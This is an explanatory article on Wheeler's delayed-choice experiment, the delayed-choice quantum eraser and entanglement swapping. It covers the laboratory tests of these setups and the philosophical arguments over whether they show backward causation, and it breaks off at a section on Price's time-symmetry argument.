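# Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment and its use in arguments about backward causation and the anthropic principle

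## The thought experiment and its laboratory test

The physicist John Archibald Wheeler published his delayed-choice thought experiment in 1978. A single photon, the smallest unit of light, enters an apparatus with two paths through it. An experimenter can either find out which path the photon took or bring the paths together and observe interference, which seems to require both paths. In Wheeler's version, the experimenter chooses only after the photon has entered. Several laboratories have since carried out the experiment, and their results agree with quantum mechanics.

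Some physicists have read Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment as evidence that a present choice can affect the past, and Wheeler used it to argue that observers take part in making the universe. How far it supports either conclusion depends on what the apparatus had recorded before the choice, whether the statistics of that record vary with the choice, and the further premise used to infer something about the past from detector readings.

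### The quantum concepts

Quantum mechanics describes a photon by a state, which assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible result of a measurement. The probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. A photon can have non-zero amplitudes for two paths at once, a state called a superposition. This differs from not knowing which path the photon took, because amplitudes that lead to the same detector add before the total is squared, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. This effect is called interference, and its visibility is the contrast between the highest and lowest counts, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Interference disappears if anything carries which-path information, meaning a trace from which someone could in principle determine the path.

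Two systems are entangled when their joint quantum state cannot be split into a separate state for each. A hidden variable is a supposed property of a system that is absent from the quantum state and helps determine measurement results. Two events are space-like separated if no signal at or below the speed of light could travel between them. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two such events came first, and relativity gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. Retrocausation is the influence of a later event, such as a choice of measurement, on an earlier one.

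### Wheeler's interferometer

The apparatus is a Mach-Zehnder interferometer. A half-silvered mirror, the first beam splitter, splits incoming light between two paths, a and b. Ordinary mirrors direct the light to a point where the paths cross, and two detectors stand beyond it. In the open configuration, the crossing point is empty, so light from path a reaches detector D1 and light from path b reaches detector D2. In the closed configuration, a second beam splitter at the crossing point mixes light from the two paths.

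Ma, Kofler and Zeilinger (2014), in *Delayed-choice gedanken experiments and their realizations*, give the quantum states for both cases. An equal beam splitter multiplies each amplitude by 1/√2, and reflection adds a factor of i, the square root of −1. Let path a be the reflected one, with an adjustable phase shift φ that depends on its length. After the first beam splitter the state is

|ψ⟩ = (1/√2)(|b⟩ + i e^(iφ) |a⟩).

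In the open configuration, each detector receives one of these two amplitudes. The factor i e^(iφ) has magnitude 1, so it doesn't affect the amplitude's squared magnitude, and each detector fires with probability 1/2 whatever the value of φ.

In the closed configuration each detector receives a contribution from both paths. At D1 the transmitted part of a meets the reflected part of b, and the amplitude is (i e^(iφ) + i)/2. At D2 light from path a has undergone a second reflection, which turns i into −1, and the amplitude is (1 − e^(iφ))/2. Squaring the magnitudes gives

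P(D1) = cos²(φ/2) and P(D2) = sin²(φ/2).

With φ = 0, every photon goes to D1 and none to D2.

The calculation depends only on the state that arrives at the crossing point and whether a beam splitter is there at that moment, not on when the choice was made. *On Wheeler's delayed-choice Gedanken experiment and its laboratory realization* (Božić, Vušković and colleagues, 2011) points out that the arriving state is the same in both configurations, so the switch affects the photon only from that point on. *Delayed Choice Experiments* (Waaijer and van Neerven, 2024) also includes the device that makes the choice, a quantum random bit generator, in the quantum state. The first beam splitter and the mirrors act only on the photon, and the generator's operation acts only on the generator, so the final joint state is the same whether the generator runs before or after the photon enters.

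### What Wheeler wanted to exclude, and what he concluded

Wheeler challenged the idea that a photon becomes a particle or a wave when it enters the interferometer, depending on the configuration ahead. If the configuration is fixed throughout, some unknown influence from it might reach the first beam splitter and affect the photon there. If the configuration is chosen only after the photon has passed that beam splitter, there is no settled configuration for the photon to adapt to when it enters.

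The idea of postponing the choice predates Wheeler. Ma and colleagues trace it to Albert Einstein in 1931 and the philosopher Grete Hermann in 1935. In 1941 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a photon that has scattered off an electron and passed through a microscope lens. The observer can still put the photographic plate in one plane to learn the electron's position, or in another to learn its momentum. Niels Bohr wrote in 1949 that the observable effects are the same whether experimenters settle their plans beforehand or while the particle is on its way.

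Wheeler's wording can be read more strongly than he intended. In *Law Without Law*, an essay assembled from pieces of 1979 to 1981, he described the experimenter as deciding, once the photon's journey is over, whether it "shall have come by one route, or by both routes". Later in the essay he called this a loose way of speaking and held that a photon has no route until an irreversible process, such as the triggering of a photodetector, has registered it. He was blunter in the 1978 paper, in a passage quoted by Catani, Leifer and colleagues (2021) in *Why interference phenomena do not capture the essence of quantum theory*. There he asked whether present choice influences past dynamics, answered no, and concluded that "the past has no existence except as it is recorded in the present". This passage contradicts Waaijer and van Neerven's description of Wheeler as having interpreted the experiment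 as retrocausation.

The apparatus records nothing until the click at the end, after the choice has been made, so there is no earlier data for the choice to alter. A puzzle about the past arises only if one adds two premises, which Catani and colleagues spell out: interference requires that the photon passed through both arms, and the absence of interference requires that it passed through one. Anyone who rejects either premise can say that the late choice changed the clicks without changing the photon's earlier history.

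### The experiment of Jacques and colleagues

Laboratory versions began in the 1980s. Alley and colleagues reported one in 1986 with random choices and several timings. The choice came 3.5 nanoseconds after the photon's entry in some runs, 5 nanoseconds before it in one run, and in another early enough for a signal to have reached the entrance. They found interference with about 90% visibility in the closed configuration and no observable interference in the open one. In 1987 Hellmuth and colleagues sent faint laser pulses through 5-metre fibres, which held the light while a shutter opened. The shutter always ended up open, so their experiment had a delay but no real choice. Faint laser light also leaves a loophole, because many of its effects can be explained by a theory in which light travels as a classical wave and turns into discrete counts only at the detector.

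In 2007 Jacques, Wu and colleagues, in *Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice GedankenExperiment*, combined true single photons with a random choice space-like separated from the photon's entry. Their source was a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in a diamond nanocrystal that emits one photon at a time when a laser pulse excites it. To check this they computed the anticorrelation parameter

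α = (N_C × N_T)/(N₁ × N₂),

where N_T is the number of trigger pulses, N₁ and N₂ are the counts at the two detectors, and N_C is the number of times both fired together. Any classical wave theory requires α to be at least 1, and ideal single photons give 0. The measured value was 0.12 ± 0.01, and stray light from the diamond sample accounts for the remainder.

The interferometer was 48 metres long. Its first beam splitter sent light of perpendicular polarisations down separate paths. At the far end, a modulator, a device that changes the polarisation of light when it receives a voltage, served as the removable beam splitter. With no voltage, light from each path went to its own detector. With the voltage on, the modulator and a prism behind it mixed the light from the two paths. A random number generator, driven by the quantum noise of a white-light beam, controlled the modulator, which could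 switch within 40 nanoseconds. The experimenters saved the raw data as it came in and sorted the detections by configuration after each run.

In the closed configuration, the counts rose and fell with the phase at 94% visibility. In the open configuration, each detector fired half the time (0.50 ± 0.01) at every phase. The team also blocked one path at a time to see which detector responded, and found that the path assignments were wrong in fewer than 1% of cases.

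In the laboratory frame, the generator made its choice at the same moment as the source emitted the photon, 48 metres away. A light signal from the choice could have met the photon only around the middle of the interferometer, well past the first beam splitter, so no influence limited to the speed of light could have carried the choice to the entrance in time. But because the choice and the photon's entry were space-like separated, their order depends on the observer. The choice came after the entry for some moving observers and before it for others. A choice that is later for every observer needs a different arrangement, such as the one Hellmuth and colleagues used, in which a light signal could have travelled from the photon's entry to the opening of the shutter.

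Jacques and colleagues concluded that the photon's behaviour in the interferometer depends on the choice of measurement. Božić and colleagues objected that the data show an effect only at and after the output beam splitter. The experiment recorded only detector counts, and the objection is right about those. Božić and colleagues also claim that the photon has wave and particle properties together in both configurations, but this is as much an interpretation as the one they reject.

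Later experiments varied the apparatus. In 2008 Jacques and colleagues made the reflectivity of the second beam splitter adjustable and confirmed that V² + D² ≤ 1, where V is the visibility of the interference and D measures how well the data distinguish the paths. Manning and colleagues repeated Wheeler's experiment in 2012 with single atoms, using laser pulses in place of mirrors. Following a 2011 proposal by Ionicioiu and Terno, other groups used a second quantum system to control the final beam splitter, which could then be in a superposition of present and absent. In *Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment with dual selections* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues made both beam splitters selectable after the photon's detection. Interference appeared only when both were present, with a visibility of up to 97.4%. They made both selections without moving a mirror, one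 by measuring an entangled partner photon, as in the quantum eraser, and the other by sorting the photons according to the output through which they left.

### Three readings of the same clicks

In the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that goes back to Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, there is no fact about the photon's path apart from the experimental arrangement. Bohr reserved the word "phenomenon" for observations together with that whole arrangement, so the open and closed configurations are two different experiments. Wheeler held a version of this view.

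In the de Broglie-Bohm theory, the photon is a particle that travels through only one arm, guided by a wave that travels through both. Inserting or removing the second beam splitter changes the wave at the crossing point and so changes where the particle goes next. *Bohmian Mechanics* (2017) notes that this account needs no retrocausation, even with a delayed choice. It is a hidden-variable theory that predicts the same detector clicks as ordinary quantum mechanics, although Wheeler had claimed in *Law Without Law* that every attempt to defend hidden variables had failed.

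The de Broglie–Bohm theory gives a surprising account of the open configuration. John Bell analysed a double-slit version in 1980, in *de Broglie–Bohm, delayed-choice double-slit experiment, and density matrix*. The two beams cross in empty space, but the wave is symmetric about the plane midway between the slits, and this symmetry prevents particles from crossing that plane. As *Consistent Quantum Measurements* (2015) recounts, a particle from the upper slit bounces back where the beams meet and reaches the upper detector, not the lower one as would be expected, and the reverse holds for the lower slit. Simulations in *How far can a pragmatist go into quantum theory?* (2015) give the same result for Wheeler's open interferometer, where a particle on path a ends at D2. *The Persistence of Memory* quotes Bell's comment that one must give up the "classical prejudice" that particles move in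 straight lines wherever no force acts.

This undermines the claim that the open configuration reveals the path. Blocking one arm and watching which detector fires does not settle the matter, because the block also removes the wave from that arm and so destroys the symmetry that turned the particle back. Under the consistent-histories interpretation, which assigns probabilities to whole sequences of quantum events, the same detector clicks do indicate the expected path, so the data cannot show which account is right.

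Critics have called the bouncing trajectories "surreal". In 1992 Englert, Scully, Süssmann and Walther described a which-path device that would register the particle in one arm while its de Broglie-Bohm trajectory ran through the other. *Why isn't every physicist a Bohmian?* gives the usual reply that only changes of position (or of the wave function) count as physical facts in the theory, so a device that stores its record in some other way does not reliably detect where the particle was. Not all of the theory's supporters accept this reply. According to *Delayed Choice Experiments and the Bohm Approach* (2016), a correct calculation for such devices allows the trajectories to cross, which removes the conflict.

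In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, measurement does not select one result. The photon's state contains both paths from the first beam splitter onwards, whatever anyone does later. The final state that Waaijer and van Neerven calculate can illustrate this interpretation, although they do not argue for it. For φ = 0 it has three parts: an open interferometer with a click at D1 (weight 1/4), an open one with a click at D2 (1/4), and a closed one with a click at the bright detector (1/2). A many-worlds theorist takes all three to be real branches, which formed in the ordinary order of time. Ma and colleagues had suggested, in a paper on a related experiment, that treating the quantum state as a real object could make future actions seem to influence past records. Waaijer and van Neerven reply that the forward calculation works whether or not one treats the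 state as real.

### What classical models can reproduce

Catani and colleagues reproduced the basic results of Wheeler's experiment without quantum mechanics, using a classical "toy field theory". The theory describes the two paths themselves, treating each as a mode of a field. Each mode always has an occupation number and a phase, both either 0 or 1, but an observer can know only one of the two. At a beam splitter, the relative phase of the incoming modes determines which outgoing mode is occupied, and the incoming occupation determines the outgoing relative phase.

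Suppose the left input is occupied and the phases are unknown. After the first beam splitter, the relative phase is known and the occupied path is random. The second beam splitter converts the known phase back into a known output, which is interference. A which-path detector in one arm randomises that arm's phase, even if the arm is empty, and the output becomes random. In this version of the delayed choice, the experimenter decides at the last moment whether to insert the detector. The relative phase and the occupied path both existed all along, and the choice determines only which of them the experimenter can infer.

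The model covers only equal beam splitters and phase shifts of 0 and π, and Catani and colleagues do not offer it as a true theory of light. Other interference effects resist explanations of this type, including the exact form of the trade-off between visibility and path information. Even so, their result weakens the popular argument by showing that the observations usually cited in delayed-choice discussions do not require accepting retrocausation or giving up an observer-independent past.

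De Raedt (2026), in *Simulating Quantum Physics Experiments One Event at a Time*, reproduces the data of Jacques and colleagues in a computer simulation where each particle takes one path. The beam splitters have internal states that adjust as particles pass, so the interference builds up in the apparatus. De Raedt does not propose the simulation as a deeper theory of nature, but it predicts a pattern different from the quantum one if a source sends 100 particles down one path, then 100 down the other, and so on. De Raedt knows of no laboratory that has tried this.

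*Causal modeling the delayed choice experiment* (Chaves, Lemos and Pienaar, 2017) shows that a classical model can reproduce every probability in Wheeler's experiment using a hidden variable with only two values. The photon acquires this variable, λ, just after the first beam splitter and the phase shift φ, and its value never depends on the later choice. λ is 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and 1 otherwise. The detector's result equals λ in the closed configuration and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of λ, in the open one.

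They then changed the experiment so that this model fails. The second beam splitter stays in place, and the late choice is between two settings of an extra phase shift σ. The experimenter uses three values of φ and two of σ. For each pair, let ⟨D_xy⟩ be the probability that one detector stays silent minus the probability that it clicks, where x labels the value of φ and y the value of σ. Every model with a two-valued λ and no retrocausation satisfies

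⟨D₀₀⟩ + ⟨D₀₁⟩ + ⟨D₁₀⟩ − ⟨D₁₁⟩ − ⟨D₂₀⟩ ≤ 3.

Quantum mechanics allows a value of 1 + 2√2, about 3.83. Two groups carried out the test in 2018 and excluded the two-valued models. *Device independent certification of a quantum delayed choice experiment* (2018) reports a version in which 140 metres of fibre delayed the photon by 710 nanoseconds. *Realization of a causal-modeled delayed-choice experiment using single photons* (2018) reports a version with a source that emits single photons on demand.

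The argument assumes that a hidden variable can hold no more information than the quantum system it imitates, here a single bit. According to *Bohr's complementarity* (2026), a classical explanation must therefore either use a larger hidden variable or invoke retrocausal influences. The assumption keeps the explanation economical, but no law of physics requires it. The de Broglie-Bohm theory violates it, since a particle's position can take infinitely many values. Chaves and colleagues calculate that a model with a two-valued hidden variable λ can match the quantum maximum only if the later choice shifts the probability of the earlier λ by at least 0.207.

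## The delayed-choice quantum eraser

Unlike Wheeler's experiment, the delayed-choice quantum eraser produces a record before the choice is made. A signal photon leaves a mark on a screen while its entangled partner, the idler photon, is still in flight. A later measurement on the idler either indicates which path the signal photon took or makes the path impossible to learn. Signal photons whose partners indicate the path show no interference fringes. The others fall into two groups, each of which shows fringes. Popular accounts often conclude that the later measurement changed what had already happened at the screen.

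### Scully and Drühl's proposal

Scully and Drühl's 1982 paper *Quantum eraser* proposed an experiment on how the information available to an observer affects measured results. Ma and colleagues describe three versions in their review. In each, two atoms replace the two slits, and a laser pulse excites one of them, which then emits a photon.

If the atom then returns to its initial state, the two atoms end up alike, so nothing indicates which one emitted the photon, and such photons build up fringes. If the atom ends in a different state, it carries which-path information and the fringes disappear, whether or not anyone examines the atoms. In the third version, a second pulse makes the changed atom emit another photon and return to its initial state. Now only this second photon carries the information. An experimenter can detect it in a way that reveals which atom it came from, or in a way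 that doesn't. Scully and Drühl's design used reflecting cavities and a fast shutter so that the experimenter could choose between the two after the first photon was on its way.

The proposal also challenged the common view that path measurements destroy interference by disturbing the particle's momentum. In a 1998 experiment with atoms, Dürr and colleagues stored the path in each atom's internal state. The fringes vanished, although the disturbance from the microwaves that recorded the path was about ten thousand times too small to blur them.

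### One pair in the experiment of Kim and colleagues

*Delayed “Choice” Quantum Eraser* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2000) describes a version with pairs of photons. An ultraviolet laser beam passes through a double slit and strikes a crystal in two regions, A and B, whose centres are 0.7 mm apart. The crystal occasionally converts one ultraviolet photon into a signal photon and an idler photon, each with twice the original wavelength. Both come from the same region, and a prism separates them.

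The signal photon passes through a lens to detector D0. A motor moves D0 sideways in small steps to map the pattern that would form on a distant screen. Light from both regions overlaps there, so a click at D0 does not show which region the pair came from.

Meanwhile, the idler travels to the beam splitter for its region, A or B, which is equally likely to transmit or reflect it. A transmitted idler reaches detector D3 if it came from A and D4 if it came from B, so a click at either detector shows which region the pair came from. A reflected idler goes to a final beam splitter, which mixes the light from the two regions and has detectors D1 and D2 at its outputs. Light from either region can reach either detector, so a click at D1 or D2 leaves no way to find out the region.

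The idler photon's route to the beam splitter where its path may divide was 2.3 metres longer than the signal photon's route to D0. The idler therefore reached the beam splitter at least 7.7 nanoseconds after the signal photon was detected, a delay much longer than the detectors' response time of about 1 nanosecond. The 1999 preprint, *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*, gives 2.5 metres and 8 nanoseconds because its figures cover the idler's route as far as the detectors.

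The team matched each click at D0 with the click from the same pair's idler and collected all four sets of matches in a single scan. Signal photons matched with D1 showed ordinary double-slit fringes. Those matched with D2 showed fringes shifted by half a period, bright where the D1 fringes were dark. Those matched with D3 showed no fringes, and the preprint reports no significant difference for D4 apart from a small shift of the centre. The total unmatched count at D0 stayed constant across the scan, so the D0 data alone showed no interference.

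The published title rightly puts "choice" in quotation marks, since no experimenter chose anything during the run. The beam splitters sent each idler one way or the other at random. Fankhauser (2018) points out in *Taming the Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* that replacing the beam splitters with movable mirrors would give the experimenter a real choice.

### An active choice at a distance

The random routing also left a loophole, because it happened after the pair's creation and the signal photon's detection, and either event could in principle have influenced it. Ma, Kofler and colleagues (2012), in *Quantum erasure with causally disconnected choice*, closed this loophole with a quantum random number generator in a separate laboratory. They entangled the signal photon's path through an interferometer with the idler's polarisation. Measuring whether the idler was horizontally or vertically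 polarised revealed the path, while measuring whether it was right or left circularly polarised erased that information.

In a 2007 experiment in Vienna, a 55-metre fibre carried the idler photon away. The choice of measurement and the measurement itself were space-like separated from the signal photon's entire passage through the interferometer. When the idler was found to be vertically polarised, the signal photon was in the expected path about 98% of the time, and there was no interference. When the idler's circular polarisation was measured instead, the signal photons matched with one result showed fringes with a visibility of 0.951 ± 0.018, and those matched with the other showed the opposite fringes.

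The team repeated the experiment with six different orderings of the events, and the results agreed within statistical error. In one ordering, the choice came after the signal photon's passage for every observer, which was impossible in the space-like arrangement of Jacques and colleagues. The visibility in that ordering was 0.946 ± 0.021.

A 2008 version placed the two measurements 144 kilometres apart, on the Canary Islands of La Palma and Tenerife. In one run, the choice followed the signal photon's passage by about 450 microseconds in the source's reference frame. Light needs about 480 microseconds to travel 144 kilometres, so the two events were still space-like separated. Each station stored its own detection times, and the team matched the two lists long afterwards.

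### Deriving the opposite fringes

The same entangled state accounts for both kinds of result. Let |A⟩ and |B⟩ be the signal photon's states from the two regions, and |a⟩ and |b⟩ the corresponding states of the idler. In the path basis, the pair's state is

|Ψ⟩ = (1/√2)(|A⟩|a⟩ + |B⟩|b⟩).

Now define the sum and difference states of the idler, |+⟩ = (|a⟩ + |b⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|a⟩ − |b⟩)/√2. Substituting them gives the same state in another form:

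|Ψ⟩ = ½(|A⟩ + |B⟩)|+⟩ + ½(|A⟩ − |B⟩)|−⟩.

A detector that responds only to |a⟩ or only to |b⟩ measures the path. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the final beam splitter instead sends the sum of the two states, |+⟩, to D1 and their difference, |−⟩, to D2.

Consider a point on the screen where light from A and B arrives with equal strength and a phase difference φ. Let p be the probability that a signal photon lands there. The joint probabilities for landing there and finding the idler in each state are

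P(+) = p|1 + e^(iφ)|²/4 = p cos²(φ/2)

P(−) = p|1 − e^(iφ)|²/4 = p sin²(φ/2).

As φ changes across the screen, one probability rises where the other falls, and their sum is always p. In a path measurement, only one term of the state contributes to each result, so each probability is p/2 and the sum is again p.

Suppose that 400 signal photons land at each of three points. With ideal detectors, the average numbers are:

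| Phase φ at the screen | Signal photons | Erasure: + / − | Path measurement: a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 / 0 | 200 / 200 |
| π/2 | 400 | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 |
| π | 400 | 0 / 400 | 200 / 200 |

At the three phases, the counts of photons matched with + are 400, 200 and 0, a fringe pattern running from bright to dark. The counts matched with − are 0, 200 and 400, which form the opposite pattern. Both choices of measurement start from the same 1,200 marks. In an experiment like that of Kim and colleagues, where half the idlers go to D1 or D2 and half to D3 or D4, the 400 photons at phase 0 would divide into 200 matched with D1, none with D2, and 100 each with D3 and D4.

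Qureshi (2025), in *The Enigma of Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*, notes that infinitely many other erasing measurements are possible, each with its own pair of shifted fringe patterns. If the experimenter uses the states (|a⟩ ± i|b⟩)/√2, for example, the same photons divide 200/200, 400/0 and 200/200. The bright point of one pattern is now at phase π/2, although the marks on the screen have not moved.

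The totals are the same for every possible measurement of the idler. For a signal photon at a given point, the idler's part of the joint state is the vector

(ψ_A|a⟩ + ψ_B|b⟩)/√2,

where ψ_A and ψ_B are the amplitudes for reaching that point from each region. A measurement amounts to choosing a set of perpendicular axes, and the probability of each result is the squared length of the vector's component along one axis. By Pythagoras's theorem these squares add up to the squared length of the whole vector, (|ψ_A|² + |ψ_B|²)/2, whichever axes the experimenter chooses. Rotating the vector, as beam splitters and phase plates do, leaves its length unchanged as well.

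The later choice therefore determines how someone can sort the recorded marks but does not change them. Nobody can use it to send a message to the past, or to a distant observer at the screen, because the unsorted marks have the same distribution whatever happens to the idler. To find the fringes, the observer needs the list of idler results, which can travel no faster than light.

### The dispute over "erasure"

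Fankhauser explains why the marks match the later measurement's results so well if that measurement does not change the marks. In the collapse interpretation, a measurement changes the quantum state of the whole pair. A signal photon detected at phase 0 leaves the idler in state |+⟩, one at phase π leaves it in |−⟩, and one at phase π/2 leaves it in (|a⟩ + i|b⟩)/√2. These states give the numbers in the table, with the earlier detection affecting the later one. When the two detections are space-like separated, some observers will say that the idler was detected first and that this changed the signal photon's state, but the predictions are the same for either order.

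Kim and colleagues, however, wrote that an entangled twin can erase or mark a photon's path information "even after the registration of the quantum itself". Kastner (2019), in *The 'Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser' Neither Erases Nor Delays*, replies that there was never any such information to erase. The pair's state can be written in either of the two forms above, and neither is more fundamental. The two opposite fringe patterns add up to the same distribution as two single-slit patterns, so the lack of fringes on the screen is not evidence that each photon took a single path. A click at D0 gives a position, and nothing that happens to the idler removes that result.

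Kastner compares the quantum eraser to an experiment on two electrons with entangled spins. A physicist measures one electron's spin along a tilted axis and later measures the other's along the vertical. The results are correlated, but nobody says that the later measurement erased information about the first electron's horizontal spin.

Kastner is right that nothing disappears from the data at the screen, but the word "eraser" is misleading only when it suggests otherwise. An experimenter could use the idler to obtain a path result until it reaches its detector, but nobody can do so after a click at D1. In this sense, the experiment erases an opportunity to obtain that result.

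Qureshi takes the argument further, developing a claim from *The Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser Leaves No Choice* (2020). It follows from the algebra that the signal photon's arrival at the screen already puts the idler into an equal superposition of |a⟩ and |b⟩. In Qureshi's view, this erases the path information before the experimenter chooses anything, so every registered photon took both paths, and a later path measurement reveals nothing about the signal photon's past. This conclusion needs the further premise that an equal superposition of the idler's states means the signal photon took both paths. The de Broglie-Bohm theory, in which each particle has one path, rejects that premise. The experimenter can also still choose what to measure on the idler.

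*Demonstration of Scully-Drühl-type quantum erasers on quantum computers* (2024) defends the opposite view, that a delayed measurement can "in a sense" affect a particle's past behaviour. *Delayed-choice quantum erasers and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox* (2022) specifies that the later measurement affects whether the particle took one path or both if one reasons counterfactually about the path. One would have to say, for example, that a photon matched with D3 took one path but would have taken both if its idler had gone to D1. This depends on the same link between interference and paths that Catani and colleagues identified in Wheeler's experiment, and the detector counts don't establish that link.

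Badhan, Pranvi and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard Quantum Mechanical Treatment to Rationalize the Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser*, compare three arrangements: one that always erases the path information, one that always measures the path, and one that mixes the two at random, as Kim and colleagues did. In all three, the calculated final states give each of the two signal detectors a probability of 1/2. They conclude that a forward-in-time description is sufficient and that the later detections filter the data. Their calculation shows that the results can be explained without retrocausation, but it does not rule retrocausation out.

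The proof above concerns only directly observable records, which Fankhauser (2022), in *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics*, separates from the unobserved things that a theory takes those records to signify. Photons could therefore still have real properties before measurement. Someone who believes they have definite paths can adopt the de Broglie-Bohm theory, which Fankhauser argues describes the photons' trajectories at every moment of the experiment without backward influence. But the theory requires an instantaneous influence between distant entangled particles. Another option is to hold, as in retrocausal models, that the later measurement affects a property nobody recorded.

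Ma and colleagues argue against a realist picture in which each signal photon behaves either definitely as a wave or definitely as a particle. With space-like separation, they say, the photon could match its behaviour to the distant choice only through faster-than-light communication. This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to rule out influences that travel faster than light or backward in time. It is weaker against the de Broglie-Bohm theory, which already accepts faster-than-light influences and doesn't make the photon switch between two natures.

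### Entanglement swapping

Peres's *Delayed choice for entanglement swapping* (2000) extended the idea from interference to entanglement. Alice and Bob each prepare entangled pairs of particles, keep one particle from each pair, and send the other to a third observer, Eve. They measure the spins of the particles they kept and record the results, each +1 or −1. The two lists are random and uncorrelated, since Alice's particles have never interacted with Bob's.

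Later, Eve takes one particle from Alice and one from Bob and measures them jointly. If 0 and 1 stand for the two spin values, her four possible results correspond to the entangled states

Φ± = (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and Ψ± = (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2.

Peres rewrites the state of the four particles so that each entangled state Eve can find is paired with the same entangled state of the particles that Alice and Bob kept. The same algebra turned the path basis into sums and differences. When Eve announces her results, Alice and Bob use them to sort their old records into four subsets, each with the statistics of entangled pairs.

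They can check this with the Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt inequality, which limits how strongly the results of separate particles can be correlated if local hidden variables determine them. It combines the average products of the results for four pairs of measurement directions, and the limit is 2. In Peres's example, each average is +1/√2 or −1/√2, and in every subset the signs combine to give a magnitude of 2√2, about 2.83. For each pair of directions, the average is positive in two subsets and negative in the other two. The four subsets are equally large, so the averages cancel in the full record, just as the two fringe patterns do.

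If Eve instead measures her two particles separately, the subsets show no entanglement. Peres concluded that there is "nothing paradoxical" in her seeming to decide afterwards whether particles that may no longer exist were entangled. The raw data already contain many subsets that look entangled, and Eve only tells Alice and Bob which records to select. Peres attributed the apparent paradox to treating the quantum state of a single system as an objective property. Svozil (2016), in *A note on the statistical sampling aspect of delayed choice entanglement swapping*, likewise analyses the effect as the selection of data after the measurements, using both quantum and classical models.

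Laboratories have carried out the procedure. In *Delayed-Choice Entanglement Swapping with Vacuum-One Photon Quantum States* (2002), the swapping measurement finished long after the detectors had absorbed the particle that Alice and Bob measured. *Experimental delayed-choice entanglement swapping* (2012) reports a photon version of Peres's proposal in which the third observer's choice and measurement came after Alice's and Bob's measurements in every frame of reference.

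## Backward causation and Newcomb's problem

The claim that a delayed choice "affects the past" may mean any of three things. The first is that the choice changes the past, so that an event that first happened one way has now happened another way. The second is that the choice influences the past, meaning that the event happened only once but would have happened differently if the experimenter had chosen differently. The third and weakest is that the choice changes only what someone can infer about the past.

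Wheeler denied that the past changes, and defenders of retrocausation do not claim that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) explains that these defenders usually assume a block universe, in which past, present and future are equally real. Nothing in the block changes, including the future. Shutting a window before a storm influences whether the floor gets wet, but it does not turn a wet future into a dry one. Retrocausation would likewise influence the past without changing it.

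### The interventionist test

Most retrocausal theories rely on an interventionist account of causation, in which A causes B if manipulating A is an effective way of manipulating B, whether or not A happens first. On this account, a barometer's needle can predict storms but does not cause them, because pushing it down does not bring on a storm.

By this test, the marks in the quantum eraser are not effects of the later choice, because changing the idler measurement does not change their distribution. Wheeler's interferometer produces no earlier record to test. Any backward influence in these experiments must therefore act on something that no detector registered, and physicists disagree about what that is, or whether it exists.

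In *Causal intuition and delayed-choice experiments*, Heaney (2020) applies the test to two accounts of Wheeler's interferometer, both of which treat the wave function as real. In the standard account, the late choice is uncorrelated with anything the wave did earlier, as Božić and colleagues pointed out. Heaney's time-symmetric account multiplies this wave by a second one that runs backwards from the detector. The product follows one path in the open configuration and both paths in the closed one, so the late choice does influence the earlier stage. The two accounts predict the same detector counts, so the experiment cannot decide between them.

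### Bell's theorem and the case for retrocausation

The main reason to take retrocausation seriously is Bell's theorem of 1964, which led to the Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt inequality. Bell assumed that hidden variables, written λ, determine the probability of each measurement result on two distant particles, and that no influence travels faster than light. These assumptions limit how strongly the results can be correlated. Experiments have repeatedly found correlations above that limit, as quantum mechanics predicts.

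The proof also assumes that the hidden variables are independent of the measurement setting α that an experimenter chooses later:

P(λ|α) = P(λ).

If the later setting influences λ, this equation is false and the theorem no longer applies. The French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard proposed this kind of influence in 1947, before Bell's work. He suggested that a measurement on one particle influences the pair's common past, and that this influence then travels forward to the other particle. This zigzag path links the particles without a faster-than-light signal between them. His supervisor, Louis de Broglie, would not let him publish the idea until 1953.

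The equation could also fail because some earlier event determines both λ and the experimenter's choice, a hypothesis called superdeterminism. In *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (Norsen and Price 2021), a dialogue between a physicist and a philosopher, Huw Price insists that retrocausality is different. Superdeterminism gives the choice and the result the same hidden cause, which undermines the reasoning behind any controlled experiment. A retrocausal theory can leave the choice as free as it ever was and make the particle's earlier state depend on it.

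Bell was not persuaded, and wrote to Price in 1988 about backward causation, "When I try to think of it I lapse quickly into fatalism." If backward causation were real, a photon from a distant galaxy would have to carry a trace of the astronomer's choice for billions of years before the astronomer made it. Price answers that Bell's worry is the ancient argument that truths about the future rule out free choice, and that this argument is no stronger in physics than in theology.

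A more practical objection is the "bilking" argument. If an earlier event E depends on a later action C, someone could wait for E and then refuse to do C. The philosopher Michael Dummett replied in 1964 that the argument works only if the person can find out about E before doing C. Price adds that finding out must also leave E undisturbed, which quantum measurements generally don't allow. In Wheeler's interferometer, for example, learning the photon's path early would require a detector in one of the arms, which would destroy the interference.

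The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats fine-tuning as the most serious objection to retrocausal theories. Nobody can send a message to the past, so a retrocausal theory must contain influences that cancel exactly in everything observable. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens argued in 2015 that any causal explanation of Bell correlations has this defect, because the simplest reason for two things to be uncorrelated is that neither affects the other. Paul Näger suggested in 2016 that the laws of nature might keep the influences in balance, so that the cancellation is not a coincidence. This is a possible answer, but it requires a law that prevents anyone from observing the influence the theory adds.

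### Price's argument from time symmetry

Price also argues for retrocausation without relying on Bell's theorem, starting from the fact that the basic laws of physics are nearly symmetric in time. Critics point out that classical physics has this symmetry without any apparent retrocausation, but *Does Time-Symmetry Imply Retrocausality?* (Price, 2010) argues that the quantum case is different.

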